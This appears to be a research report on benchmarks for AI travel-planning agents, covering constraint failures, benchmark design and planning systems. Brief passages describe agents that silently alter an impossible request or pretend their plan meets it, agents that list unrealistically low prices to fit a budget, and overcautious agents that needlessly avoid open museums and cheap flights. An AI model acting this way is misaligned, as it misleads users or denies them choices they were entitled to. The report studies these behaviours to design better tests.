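| 13:20 | Arrive at the Bunker | Arrive by 13:45 |
| 14:00–18:00 | Berlin Story Bunker | Enter at 14:00, stay at least 240 minutes |
| 18:12 | Arrive at the Dom | Arrive by 18:15 |
| 18:30–20:30 | Berliner Dom | Enter at 18:30, stay at least 120 minutes |
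| 21:00–23:00 | Dinner at Rutz | Stay at least 120 minutes |

The tightest connection is from the Bunker to the Dom. The visit ends at 18:00, the taxi takes 12 minutes and the family must arrive 15 minutes early, so the earliest possible entry is 18:27, with three minutes to spare.

If the agent starts the day an hour later, at 11:00, lunch runs until 14:10 and the family misses the Bunker's 14:00 entry. They could take a 15:00 slot if the Bunker had one, but they would come out at 19:00 and miss the Dom, so an entry time that seems fine in the morning can rule out an evening visit.

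The agent also has to interpret some of the values. The two young adults want to understand German history as a whole, which calls for the longer, four-hour visit to the Bunker. The family asks to finish every visit within opening hours but is willing to use extended hours, so the agent has to check that the Dom is open until 20:30 that evening.

An agent could collect everything it needs for this day in about 14 tool calls: three lists of venues, five guides, five booking pages and the table of journey times. That is less than half its allowance, so the limit on tool calls shouldn't prevent it from finding the facts.

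### Scores with text and with screenshots

The team tested ten models with text and seven of them with screenshots. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best in both. Five people with graduate-level education reached a feasibility rate of 77.86% on a sample of 30 tasks, so most of the days are manageable, though not easy.

The latest published results appear to be in ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (mid-2026). The card repeats the February rates for GPT-5.2, so the new scores should be comparable with the old ones.

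| Model | Reported | Feasible with text | Feasible with screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | 32.67% | 19.33% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | February 2026 | 21.33% | 14.00% |
| GPT-5.1 | February 2026 | 16.67% | 2.67% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | February 2026 | 14.67% | 8.00% |
| Seed2.0 Lite | Mid-2026 | 24.0% | 14.0% |
| Seed2.0 Pro | Mid-2026 | 23.3% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | Mid-2026 | 15.3% | 2.7% |
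| Gemini 3 Flash | Mid-2026 | 13.3% | 7.3% |

None of the newly reported models beat GPT-5.2, but several are smaller and cheaper, and there seem to be no scores for the leading models of late 2026. The 32.67% is therefore a poor guide to what agents can do now.

ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) reports a much higher score for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 41.3% with screenshots, counting the best of five attempts. In the February results, the same model made a feasible plan for only 2.67% of tasks. At that rate, five attempts would solve only about 13% of tasks even if each succeeded on different ones. The earlier test must have used easier tasks, different scoring or a different setup, so its scores can't show whether models have improved since.

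Both models produced fewer feasible plans when they had to read the slots from screenshots instead of text. GPT-5.2 fell from 49 to 29, and GPT-5.1 from 25 to four. The days were just as tightly scheduled in both formats, so the drop is good evidence that getting facts off a page matters.

Still, GPT-5.2 failed about two-thirds of the tasks with text. When its plan was feasible, it got 85.34% of the prices and hotel choices right, about the same as the human participants (84.76%). Its feasible plans probably came from easier tasks, so this doesn't show that GPT-5.2 chooses hotels as well as people do, but it suggests that most of the gap between GPT-5.2 and people is in timing.

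Having to consider prices and hotels also had little effect on GPT-5.2's scheduling. When the team told agents to ignore both on all 150 tasks, GPT-5.2's feasibility with text rose by less than one percentage point, to 33.33%. Doubao-1.8-Pro, ByteDance's own model, improved more, from 8.67% to 18.00%.

### Which conditions the plans broke

Entry slots caused the most trouble. The team grouped them with opening windows and averaged the results of the seven models it tested in both versions.

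| Condition | Satisfied with text | Satisfied with screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Entry slot and opening window | 27% | 16% |
| Minimum stay | 42% | 30% |
| Travel and arrival buffer | 40% | 35% |

These percentages are shares of tasks, not of visits. An agent that chose three of the four Berlin entry times correctly would presumably still count as failing on entry slots. The percentages therefore make agents look worse at choosing any single slot than they are.

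GPT-5.2 got at least one entry time wrong in 99 of its 101 failures on the 150 text tasks. It satisfied the entry slots in 51 tasks, and 49 of those plans were feasible, meaning they satisfied every condition. It did much better on the travel and arrival buffer, which it satisfied in 113 tasks.

An agent could choose a wrong entry time because it missed a fact or because it planned poorly. In one reported failure, an exhibition tour was available at 14:00, 16:00 and 17:00, but the agent scheduled it for the morning. It had either not found the tour times or not used them. Another agent might choose a free slot that leaves too little time for the next visit. The automatic check only tests whether the visit starts at an expected time, so it would reject both plans without showing which mistake each agent had made.

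The arrival check compares the arrival time in the plan with the start of the visit, but none of the three published timing checks compares the length of the taxi ride with the journey table. An agent that invented a five-minute ride might pass, so the 40% for travel could be too high.

### More than ten constraints

Feasibility also fell sharply as the number of hard constraints rose. Averaged over the ten models with text, it was 36.3% for tasks with six or seven hard constraints, 18.3% for eight or nine, 3.4% for ten or eleven, and 3.1% for twelve or more. GPT-5.2 stayed above 40% up to nine constraints and then fell to 13.5% at ten or eleven.

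Models produced feasible plans for 36.3% of tasks with six or seven constraints but only 3.4% of those with ten or eleven, a steeper drop than the extra chances to fail would cause on their own. If errors were independent, the models met each constraint in the first group about 86% of the time. At the same reliability, they would have produced feasible plans for about 19% of the tasks with ten or eleven constraints.

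The team interprets this as a limit of around ten on the number of constraints models can plan with, but the evidence for a limit at that number is weak. The team sorted existing tasks by their number of constraints instead of adding constraints to the same trip one at a time, and the tasks with more constraints probably also had more fixed entry times and less slack. Many of the tasks are also variations on the same scenario, with different travellers or tickets, so a few awkward scenarios could account for much of the drop.

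The number of constraints at which agents start to fail also depends on the benchmark and the method. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) reports that a plain agent passed 2.1% of TravelPlanner requests with five or more constraints, while a system that coordinates several agents passed 36.8%.

### Putting every value in the prompt

To separate planning from finding facts, the team selected the 30 tasks with the most fixed entry times (five each). It then put all the city's hard-constraint values (free slots, opening hours, minimum stays, journey times and arrival buffers) into the agent's prompt, so the agent no longer had to search for anything.

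| Model, February 2026 | Feasible when the agent retrieved the values | Feasible with the values in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 36.67% (11 tasks) | 36.67% (11 tasks) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.67% (5) | 20.00% (6) |
| GPT-5.1 | 13.33% (4) | 16.67% (5) |
| Doubao-1.8-Pro | 13.33% (4) | 3.33% (1) |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 10.00% (3) | 10.00% (3) |

The five models together produced 27 feasible plans when they had to retrieve the values and 26 when they were given the full list. If missing information had been the main obstacle, they should have done much better with the list. GPT-5.2 had 19 failures in each condition.

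The supplied values helped a little with individual constraints. The share of hard constraints that the plans broke fell by 2.9 to 5.2 percentage points for four of the models, but rose by 2.5 points for GPT-5.2. Even for those four models, the improvement was rarely enough to make the whole day's plan work.

The comparison seems to use the text version as its baseline, since the team tested DeepSeek v3.2 only with text. So it doesn't contradict the screenshot results. Agents that read structured text gained almost nothing when the prompt included the same kind of information, but an agent that struggles to read greyed-out buttons in screenshots might gain a lot.

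### How far the result goes

Thirty tasks are probably enough to rule out that supplying the values fixes most failures, but too few to rule out that it fixes one in ten. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 11 of the 30, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 54% for its success rate. The scores are consistent with a single attempt per task.

The two prompts differed in more than the values. The usual instructions let a visit run past closing time if the booking page offers a late slot, unless the user objects. The prompt with supplied values required every visit to end within opening hours. An agent that obeyed this stricter rule could fail a task whose expected solution used a late slot. That might have hidden some of the benefit of supplying the values, although the published results don't show how many tasks it affected. On the other hand, the new prompt left out prices and hotels, which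 should have made planning slightly easier.

The difficulty of these 30 tasks is also unclear. They had the largest number of fixed entry times, but GPT-5.2 did slightly better on them (36.67%) than on the full benchmark (32.67%). That seems inconsistent with its 13.5% score on tasks with ten or eleven hard constraints, because a day with five entry times and a minimum stay for each visit would normally have at least ten hard constraints. The selected tasks may have had fewer constraints of other kinds, or the scores may vary a lot between runs.

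Knowing the opening hours and free slots probably helps least on a crowded day. In the December example, an agent that learns about the Monday closure only has to find another museum, but one that learns about the Bunker's 14:00 slot still has to fit lunch, two other sights and a dinner around it. Missing facts could be a much larger share of the problem on trips with looser schedules, but the team didn't test those.

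### A list of facts and the fact that matters

An agent may also miss a value it has been given. The prompt covered the attractions, restaurants and hotels of a whole city, so the agent still had to pick out the right venues and dates and compare them with the plan. It also had to infer from the request whether the travellers wanted a quick look or a long visit. Of the six steps described earlier, the agent no longer had to find a fact, but it still had to read it and compare it with the trip.

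This limits WorldTravel's value as evidence against the claim that environmental constraints are "harder to detect". WorldTravel does show that when a trip is tightly scheduled, a broken constraint is weak evidence that the agent missed a fact. DeepPlanning supports the same conclusion, since the most frequent errors it found were failures to fit the parts of a plan together. But neither study shows that agents had noticed all the relevant facts before they failed.

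Results from other tasks suggest that pointing out the relevant fact helps more than supplying a long list. Models did well on the car-wash puzzles when a sentence stated the constraint, and agents did better in LiveGeo when Zhou and colleagues told them about each relevant change. In both cases, the researchers had already selected the relevant facts.

The tasks were also less crowded than a day with five fixed entry times, so the difference could come from the selection or from the easier planning. WorldTravel's test doesn't separate these explanations, because it never gave agents a short note with only the values that ruled out their first plan. If such a note raised feasibility much more than the full list did, the agents were probably overlooking facts they already had. If the note made no difference either, the problem would more likely be scheduling.

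## How can a benchmark test for missed environmental constraints?

A crowded itinerary can break a constraint because the agent missed a fact or because it scheduled badly. A benchmark for missed facts should therefore keep the scheduling easy and control where each fact appears. No published travel benchmark seems to do this fully, but most of the parts exist.

### Six requirements

| Requirement | Reason | In the December trip |
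|---|---|---|
| The value is absent from the request and the agent's instructions | Otherwise the agent can comply without looking anything up | Neither text mentions the Monday closure |
| A tool call can reveal the value | Otherwise the agent can only guess | The museum's record lists its closing day |
| The obvious plan breaks the constraint | Otherwise a careless agent passes | The friends want a museum on a Monday |
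| A valid alternative exists, or refusal is the right answer | Otherwise every agent fails | Another museum opens on Mondays |
| Code checks the plan | A language model acting as judge could overlook the same closing day | Code compares the date with the record |
| A log keeps every tool call and result | The plan alone doesn't show whether the agent looked | The museum's record is in the log or it isn't |

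Sirdeshmukh and Wetter required every hidden condition in their phone scenarios to be discoverable, and *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why that matters. It contains seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions. One version states everything, and the other six leave the goal, the context or the constraints ambiguous or missing. The team ran five models in four harnesses (programs that manage a model's context and tool calls), totaling 20,160 runs. Unclear or missing constraints lowered the task completion rate by only 2.1 points but the compliance rate by 73.0 points.

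A test of only the finished work would have missed nearly all of that loss. But the 73-point loss makes the agents look more careless than they were. Many of the constraints are access rules, such as a ban on reading a credentials file, and Huang and colleagues checked compliance even with rules nobody had disclosed to the agent. An agent can't look up a ban that appears nowhere the way it can look up a museum's closing day.

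Test designers need to word requests carefully so that the obvious plan fails. The four friends asked for any museum on the last day, so an agent could pass by luck if it picked a small gallery that opens on Mondays. If they ask for the highest-rated museum, and that is the main museum, a careless agent will probably choose it. Similarly, asking for the cheapest outbound flight steers the agent towards the one with two seats left.

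The designers also need to raise the budget. With the next cheapest flight, the original budget left only 80 yuan per person for three days of meals, so the task barely had a solution. A budget of 7,000 yuan would leave 330 yuan per person, the same amount the friends expected with the cheaper flight. The designers can then run an exhaustive search to confirm that at least one valid plan remains.

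A benchmark should include some tasks with no solution, for example one where the friends insist on the main museum and can travel only on that Monday. *AgentHabit* (2026), a study of how agents behave on everyday tasks, sorts responses to impossible requests into four types. The agent can explain the conflict, explain it and offer an alternative, change the request without saying so, or pretend that its plan meets the request. Scoring only the itinerary doesn't distinguish an agent that openly suggests another museum from one that switches museums without telling the user.

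### TREK

TREK, a July 2026 benchmark by Qi and colleagues, comes closest to meeting the requirements on automatic checking and refusal. It has 800 tasks, 267 of which have no solution. Agents search 212,530 synthetic records of flights, hotels, attractions and rental cars in 375 cities. Because the team generated the records itself, it could make prices, places and routes consistent and calculate which trips were possible.

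Code does all the scoring. Each solvable task comes with a reference itinerary that gets the maximum score of 1.0, which proves that at least one answer can earn it. Fifteen annotators rated how realistic and easy to follow these itineraries were, giving an average of 4.25 out of 5. The team revised the itineraries that got low ratings or that annotators disagreed on.

The benchmark scores agents on nine dimensions. Seven check whether the plan includes everything the user asked for, covers the required cities (one dimension for single-city trips and one for multi-city trips), stays within budget, meets unstated needs, uses only real records and keeps visits within opening hours. Another checks whether the traveller has time to get from place to place, and the last checks whether the agent correctly refuses impossible tasks. A plan counts as fully feasible only if it gets full marks on every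 dimension that applies.

GPT-5.6 produced a fully feasible plan for 46.2% of the solvable tasks, the best result among 15 models. The median model reached 6.6% and the weakest 0.0%.

| Model, July 2026 | Fully feasible plans | Correct refusals | Unstated needs met | Opening-hours check passed | Travel-time check passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 46.2% | 97.0% | 46.3% | 94.6% | 86.7% |
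| Kimi-K2.5 | 17.1% | 93.6% | 26.9% | 83.1% | 49.3% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking (median) | 6.6% | 87.3% | 25.1% | 70.0% | 31.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.9% | 91.0% | 22.7% | 89.9% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.4% | 23.2% | 8.8% | 36.0% | 6.2% |

GPT-5.6 met all the unstated needs on 46.3% of the tasks that had any, and it passed each other dimension on at least 86.7% of applicable tasks. The team couldn't test Anthropic's Claude models from its location, and the results predate the leading models of late 2026, so GPT-5.6's score on unstated needs isn't a current limit.

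The 46.3% also doesn't measure missed environmental constraints, because it includes needs such as step-free access, which come from the user. The opening-hours column is more relevant, and GPT-5.6 failed only 5.4% of tasks there. But this test was fairly easy, because the agent's instructions include the rule about opening hours, and nothing in the published procedure for generating tasks makes the most likely visit time fall outside those hours.

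The impossible tasks fall into three types, with 89 of each: the user insists on a hotel, attraction or type of car that doesn't exist, no direct flight connects two of the cities, or the budget is too low for any valid plan. To score, the agent has to refuse and name the correct cause, which it can choose from the three listed in its instructions. Qi and colleagues mention opening-hour conflicts and capacity limits as natural additions, which would cover both problems in the December trip.

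A scorer can also be too lenient even when the reference plans score perfectly. About 26% of the timed visits in the reference plans were shorter than the minimum in the attraction's own record, so the team required only 60 minutes, or the recorded minimum if that was shorter. This is reasonable if the recorded minimums are too long, but a plan can now get full marks while allowing only an hour for a museum with a recorded minimum of three hours.

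### Which benchmarks have the data?

| Benchmark | Daily opening hours | Closing days | Seats or entry slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREK | Yes | No | No |
| ChinaTravel | Yes | No | No |
| WorldTravel | Yes | Yes | Entry slots with their availability |
| DeepPlanning | Yes | Yes | Seat status for flights; a count or status for trains |

A Monday closure can't arise in TREK because none of its search tools takes a date and its itineraries label days only as "day1", "day2" and so on. Its flight records have times and prices but no seats. TREK therefore tests only one of the two or three kinds of environmental constraint that the December trip involves, daily opening hours.

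ChinaTravel, by Shao and colleagues, has a tool that reports whether an attraction is open at a given time, but it doesn't take a date. The evaluator multiplies the ticket price by the number of tickets, so it will catch an agent that pays for three people instead of four, but not one that buys four tickets for a flight with two seats left, because the data don't record how many seats there are.

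WorldTravel and DeepPlanning have richer data, and DeepPlanning deliberately includes closures and scarce tickets. But neither benchmark pairs each task with a version that states the constraint, so neither can measure how much difference stating it makes.

### ChinaTravel's constraint language

A benchmark with a fixed list of checks can test only the conditions its designers thought of. Shao and colleagues instead built a small programming language with 35 functions that extract facts from a plan, such as the cost, type or end time of an activity. Anyone who can write a few lines of Python can combine them into a new check. For example, a user might want to spend no more than 1,000 yuan on food:

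```
food = 0
for each activity in the plan:
    if it is breakfast, lunch or dinner:
        food = food + its cost
pass if food is at most 1000
```

TravelPlanner can check a total budget but cannot express a separate budget for meals. ChinaTravel can express one in a short check without changing the evaluator, and a seat check would be just as short if the flight records had a seat field.

An agent can appear to meet a user's requirements by ignoring facts, such as by listing prices that are too low to make a plan fit a budget. The benchmark therefore also reports a conditional logical pass rate, which counts a satisfied requirement only if the whole plan passes the environmental checks. On the easier synthetic tasks, a plain GPT-4o agent with one worked example in its prompt met 89.4% of the individual user requirements, but its conditional rate was zero because none of its plans passed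 every environmental check.

### TripCraft's graded timing scores

*TripCraft* (Chaudhuri, Purkar and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,000 requests for trips in the United States. It scores timing on a continuous scale to distinguish a slightly rushed visit from an absurd one. Most of the scoring parameters come from itineraries written by 25 graduate students.

The score for one attraction visit depends on its length *d* and on the number of attractions *n*:

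score = exp(−(d − μ)² / 2σ²) × λⁿe^(−λ) / n!

Here μ is the expected length of the visit, σ is how much lengths usually vary, and λ is the usual number of attractions for that type of traveller. A museum visit has a base length of three hours, which the formula shortens to 2.64 hours for an adventurous traveller who sees two attractions on a three-day trip. With σ = 1.09 and λ = 1.91, a visit of that length scores 0.27 and a visit of 1.5 hours scores 0.16. The 0.27 is close to the maximum for this traveller, because the part of the formula that depends on *n* never exceeds about 0.28.

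These scores measure how typical the timing is, not whether the visit can happen. The 2.64-hour visit still scores 0.27 if the museum is closed that day. The meal score, which follows a bell curve around the usual time and length, has the same limitation. One set of parameters puts the ideal lunch at 14:40, lasting about an hour. The restaurant in the December example closes from 14:00 to 17:00, so a lunch there could get a nearly perfect score even though the friends couldn't eat it. Graded scores are useful for comparing plans that already work, but a benchmark also needs a pass-or-fail check for closing days.

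### Three versions of the December trip

To test whether agents miss facts because nobody mentioned them, researchers could give the agents three versions of each task. Each task would have one planted obstacle. The user would ask for the highest-rated museum in one set of tasks and the cheapest outbound flight in another.

| Version | What the request says | What the data say | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|---|
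| Stated | The main museum closes on Mondays | It closes on Mondays | The next-best museum |
| Data only | Nothing about closing days | It closes on Mondays | The next-best museum |
| Absent | Nothing about closing days | It closes on Tuesdays | The main museum |
| Stated | The cheapest flight has two seats left | Two seats left | The next cheapest flight |
| Data only | Nothing about seats | Two seats left | The next cheapest flight |
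| Absent | Nothing about seats | Twenty seats left | The cheapest flight |

The stated and data-only versions differ by only one sentence in the request, and the data-only and absent versions differ by only one field in the database. The budget, the dates and the agent's instructions are the same in every version.

The extra sentence makes the stated request slightly longer, which could account for part of the difference between the versions. The other two versions should each include an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as a remark about the weather, because adding one lowered accuracy on the car-wash puzzles.

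In the stated version, the agent still has to notice that 14 December is a Monday and choose another museum. If it fails there too, the problem lies in comparing or planning, because it was given the closing day. If it fails only in the data-only version, it probably didn't find the closing day or didn't take it in.

### A short checker

The checker needs the plan in a structured form, the database and the number of travellers.

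```
function check(plan, data, travellers):
    errors = empty list

    for flight in plan.flights:
        record = data.find_flight(flight.number, flight.date)
        if record is missing:
            add "no such flight" to errors
        else if record.seats_left < travellers:
            add "too few seats" to errors

    for visit in plan.visits:
        record = data.find_venue(visit.venue_id)
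        if record is missing:
            add "no such venue" to errors
        else if weekday(visit.date) is in record.closing_days:
            add "closed that day" to errors

    return errors
```

For the original December plan, it would return "too few seats" for the outbound flight and "closed that day" for the museum. It would also approve an empty plan, which breaks no constraint, so the test also needs to check that the plan includes the flight or museum that the version calls for. Qi and colleagues closed a similar loophole by requiring at least one visit in every city where the traveller sleeps.

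A few more lines of code can search the log for the museum's record and note whether the result included the closing day. Researchers can then separate agents that never looked up the record from those that did and chose the museum anyway. They can also identify lucky passes, where the agent picked an open museum without checking.

An agent can look up a constraint and still violate it. TREK gave its agents a free tool that returned the minimum travel time between two places, using the same formula as the scorer. In TREK's logs, Grok-4.3 called the tool on 1.5% of tasks and failed the travel-time check on 76.2%. Qwen3-Next-80B called it on 95.6% and failed on 93.8%. A benchmark that gave credit for the lookup alone would have ranked Qwen far ahead of Grok.

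### What 200 pairs would show

Suppose researchers run one agent on 200 matched pairs and get these results (the numbers are invented):

| | Passes data-only version | Fails data-only version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes stated version | 134 | 50 | 184 |
| Fails stated version | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Total | 142 | 58 | 200 |

The agent passes 92% of the stated versions (184 of 200) and 71% of the data-only versions (142 of 200), a gap of 21 percentage points. Only pairs with different outcomes contribute to the gap. The agent passes just the stated version in 50 pairs and just the data-only version in 8, which gives (50 − 8) / 200 = 0.21.

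The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary if the researchers drew another 200 pairs of the same kind:

√(50 + 8 − (50 − 8)² / 200) / 200 = √49.18 / 200 ≈ 0.035

The standard error is about 3.5 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14 to 28 points. A gap this large is very unlikely to be chance, but the true gap could be 16 points or 26. Halving the standard error would take about 800 pairs.

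The eight tasks that the agent passes only when the request leaves the constraint out may be due to chance, because language models often give different answers to the same prompt. If chance affects both directions equally, it also explains about eight of the 50 tasks that the agent passes only when the request states the constraint, which leaves the 42 that make up the gap. Running each version several times would show how much the outcomes vary.

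Matching adds little precision in this example, since two separate sets of 200 tasks with the same pass rates would give a standard error of 3.7 points. Its main benefit is that both versions have the same museum, dates and alternatives, so the gap can't come from one set of tasks being harder.

The calculation also treats the 200 pairs as independent. If the researchers wrote 20 scenarios and made ten small variations of each, an agent that misunderstands one scenario could fail all ten variations. The true uncertainty would then be larger, and the researchers should calculate it from differences between scenarios.

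### Agents that avoid options needlessly

An agent could pass every stated and data-only version without reading any records, just by avoiding popular museums on Mondays and never booking the cheapest flight. Its gap would be zero, so it would appear to attend perfectly to the data.

The absent version exposes this habit because the main museum is open and the cheapest flight has plenty of seats, but the cautious agent still avoids both. The friends therefore miss the museum they wanted and each pay 250 yuan more for the flight. Li and colleagues used the same kind of control for their car-wash puzzles, and every model they tested sometimes applied a constraint that wasn't there.

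Suppose two agents get these (also invented) results:

| Agent | Avoids the blocked option, data-only version | Avoids the same option when it is available | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the records | 71% | 5% | 66 points |
| Avoids risky options | 90% | 80% | 10 points |

The second agent books fewer closed museums, but its choices depend very little on whether the museum is closed. A benchmark made up entirely of data-only tasks would rank it first. Some travellers may mind needless caution as much as arriving at a closed museum and others may not, so it makes sense to report both columns as well as the difference.

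The control works only if the request gives the agent a reason to choose the main museum. If the friends would accept any museum, picking another one is not a mistake. An agent may also avoid an option for a good reason that the designers overlooked, such as a long journey from the hotel. The designers should confirm by search that the main museum is the best choice in every absent version.

### Rules in the agent's instructions

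Almost every benchmark tells the agent some of the rules. This can be fair, because a traveller might disagree with a scorer about when lunch should be, but it changes what the test measures. When Chaudhuri and colleagues added their preferred meal times and lengths to the prompt, GPT-4o's meal score on seven-day trips rose from 0.61 to 0.80. But the share of plans that passed every constraint fell from 3.47% to 1.74% on three-day trips and from 1.74% to 0.43% on five-day trips, although those rates represent only a few plans.

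In the three-version test, a general rule such as "visit attractions only when they are open" can't create a false gap, because it appears in every version. But it could hide a real one by reminding the agent to look at opening hours. Researchers could run the test with and without the rule to see how much it helps the agent. An instruction that names the "closing_dates" field would reveal too much, because it would tell the agent exactly where the obstacle is.

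### Unequal numbers of constraints

Qi and colleagues call unstated needs the "universal bottleneck" because GPT-5.6 failed them four times as often as any other dimension. But a trip has only one budget check, while it can have many checks for unstated needs. If two types of traveller visit two cities, and the scorer checks a hotel and an attraction for each type in each city, the plan has to pass eight checks. An agent that passes each one 91% of the time, independently, would pass all eight on only 47% of tasks, almost exactly GPT-5.6's result.

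Unstated needs may still be harder for agents to meet, but the published rates can't establish this. The matched pair avoids the problem because it tests the same constraint both stated and unstated.

### Partial credit and all-or-nothing scores

The choice of score can also hide a real gap. On ChinaTravel's easier tasks, the GPT-4o agent passed 68.1% of the individual environmental checks, but none of its plans passed all of them. If Shao and colleagues had stated a closing day in half of those tasks, the all-or-nothing score would probably have stayed at zero in both halves, regardless of whether the agent noticed the closing days.

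This problem is milder for stronger agents. If 40% of an agent's plans are otherwise correct, and its other mistakes are independent of the planted constraint, a gap of 21 points shrinks to about 8 on the score for the whole plan. Partial credit shrinks the gap even more. If a plan's score is the average of 25 checks and only one of them concerns the planted constraint, the 21-point gap falls to less than one point.

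The main result should therefore be whether the plan respected the planted constraint and included the required flight or museum. The whole-plan score is still worth reporting because a traveller needs every part of the plan to work.

### Errors in reading the plan

Code can check a visit's date only if it can find the date in the plan. TripCraft requires each day's places as a line of text containing names, times and the nearest public transport stop, so a program or language model has to extract the visits first. If it misreads 3% of visits, about 17% of plans with six visits will contain at least one mistake that the agent didn't make.

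These errors could also differ between versions. An agent that knows the main museum is closed on Mondays may write that it left the museum out for that reason, and a crude parser could count that sentence as a visit. The agent would then lose points for explaining a correct decision.

Qi and colleagues avoid most of this by making the agent submit its plan through a tool with separate fields for the venue, the city, and the start and end times. They count a missing or unreadable visit time as a violation, so an agent can't avoid the opening-hours check by leaving the time out. As a result, some of the failures they count are formatting errors. Reporting those separately would keep them from being mistaken for missed closing days.

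### Data that never sell out

A fixed sandbox makes results repeatable but removes one of the main reasons bookings fail. In *VeriTrip* (2026), the dates of a hotel stay don't affect the search results, so no hotel is ever full. *Trip+* (2026) describes its prices as reference costs, "not live inventory or fares". But it reveals some closures and availability changes only later in the conversation, then checks whether the agent revises its itinerary.

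This is less of a problem for closing days, since a museum that closes on Mondays usually does so for years. The test only needs dates that fall on different days of the week and include some holidays. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), which also uses stored data, spreads its departure dates from September 2025 to May 2026 for a similar reason.

A benchmark needs to store seat availability as an exact number that can change, rather than a label such as "Limited". *BehaviorPilot* (2026), a method for generating practice tasks for agents, includes an airline database that stores the seats available at each fare as a whole number and rejects any value above the capacity. With such a field, a booking tool could subtract the seats it sells and reject a request for four when only two are left.

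A sandbox could then test whether agents recheck availability before they pay, by reducing the number of available seats after the first search but before the booking. An event such as the agent's first hotel search should trigger the change, because a change at a fixed time would affect slow agents more than fast ones. The checker would also have to use the number of seats available at booking, or it would approve purchases of seats that were no longer available.

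## What reduces these errors?

An agent that never opens a museum's record needs a different fix from one that reads the closing day but later fails to use it. Several planning systems published since September 2025 score far higher on TravelPlanner than plain agents do. But most changed several steps at once, and the benchmark's only constraint resembling a closing day is the minimum stay at a hotel or flat. Results for individual components and constraints are therefore more useful here than overall pass rates.

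### Listing the constraints before planning

*ATLAS*, which researchers at Google Cloud and the University of Wisconsin-Madison released in September 2025, divides the work among five language-model agents. The first searches for transport, lodging, restaurants and attractions. The second, the constraint manager, reads the request and the search results and lists everything the plan must satisfy. It takes the budget from the request, a minimum stay from a hotel's record, and rules such as returning to the home city from general knowledge. Its use of retrieved records distinguishes this method from only prompting a model to list preconditions, which did little for the car-wash puzzles.

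A planner then drafts an itinerary and a checker compares it with the list. If the draft breaks a constraint, the checker sends it back with the reasons, up to three times. If the checker concludes that no plan can work with the data collected so far, a search advisor works out what is missing and asks for another search. For example, if the chosen city has no lodging that both accepts young children and offers a private room, the advisor suggests another city.

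With Gemini 2.5 Pro, ATLAS passed 44.4% of TravelPlanner's 180 validation tasks. The best alternative, a multi-agent system called PMC, passed 23.3%, and a plain ReAct agent passed 20.6%. On the 1,000 test tasks, ATLAS passed 35.0% and the best alternative passed 22.7%. The model mattered about as much as the method, since ATLAS with Claude Sonnet 4 passed only 23.3% of the validation tasks.

The researchers also switched parts of the system off, using Gemini 2.5 Pro and the validation tasks.

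| Component | Pass rate without it | Pass rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint list | 30.0% | 44.4% |
| Up to three checks of each draft, with no further searches | 17.8% | 31.1% |
| Up to five further searches, with three checks after each | 31.1% | 44.4% |

Most of the benefit came early. One check raised the pass rate to 29.4%, and one further search raised it from 31.1% to 40.6%. Missing information was therefore an obstacle on TravelPlanner, but on WorldTravel's crowded days, supplying every value made almost no difference.

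ATLAS broke the minimum-stay rule 4 times, compared with 33 times for a version without checks or further searches. The researchers credit the constraint manager, though the two versions also differed in other ways. The result is still the clearest sign that an agent can be made to respect a condition that appears only in the data.

Many of the remaining failures had little to do with the environment. ATLAS often repeated a restaurant or combined flights with a rental car. TravelPlanner forbids both, though many travellers wouldn't mind either. When the researchers gave the constraint manager those two rules, the pass rate rose from 44.4% to 59.4%.

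### A live test with feedback

The ATLAS team also replaced the sandbox with Google Search and ran the validation requests with new dates in August 2025. After each plan, they told the agent which constraints it had broken and let it try again.

| System | First plan | After one round of feedback | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 26.1% | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| ReAct | 21.1% | 51.7% | 58.9% |
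| Single agent without this division of work | 3.9% | 17.2% | 27.2% |

The 83.9% measures how well ATLAS repairs a plan after someone has found the mistakes. A traveller who doesn't know that a museum closes on Mondays can't point out that mistake, so the 26.1% is closer to what such a traveller would get, and ATLAS led ReAct by only five points on that measure. The test also left out room types and house rules, which the researchers couldn't reliably find online, and it kept TravelPlanner's other constraints, which don't include opening hours.

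Feedback raised the share of ATLAS's plans in which every detail came from the search results and passed a fact-check from 76.1% to 92.2%, while ReAct's share stayed at about 76%. A language model with its own search tool did the fact-checking, so these figures are less certain than figures from checks against a fixed database.

### Shared limits for several planners

*HiMAP-Travel* (March 2026) addresses a later problem, in which an agent knows a limit but loses track of it as the plan grows. A coordinator assigns each day a city, a role such as departure or full stay, and a suggested budget. Separate planners then work on the days in parallel, so Monday's search results don't fill up the context of Saturday's planner.

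The planners share a small record of the money spent, the venues used and the means of transport between cities. Before a planner can add a restaurant, a program checks the choice against this record and rejects it if it would exceed the total budget or repeat a venue. If a planner can't complete its day, it reports the reason, such as a budget shortfall, and the coordinator revises how the trip is divided, for up to three rounds.

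On five-day trips, an agent that planned the days in sequence stayed within budget 98% of the time on day one but only 42% on day five, while HiMAP-Travel went from 99% to 91%. Overall, HiMAP-Travel passed 52.65% of the test tasks with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, compared with 43.98% for a sequential system with the same model, tools and type of training.

Its lead is much wider on tasks with five or more constraints (36.8% against 2.1%), but that comparison is with a plain ReAct agent without that training, and only 40 of the 180 validation tasks have that many constraints. The closely matched comparison is the better estimate of how much the division into days helps.

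Removing the shared record lowered the validation pass rate by 9.6 points, and the rate of repeated venues rose from 8% to 34%. Removing the coordinator lowered the pass rate by 13.0 points, mostly because of budget failures. But the shared record doesn't cover minimum stays or the timing of visits, which the language model still has to get right. A seat count or a closing day would be easy to add to such a record, provided an agent had looked it up first.

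*State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) applies the same idea more broadly, turning each TravelPlanner constraint into a condition that the agent must certify before the plan can advance. Checking early saves work because the agent can discover that day one of a seven-day itinerary is impossible before planning the rest.

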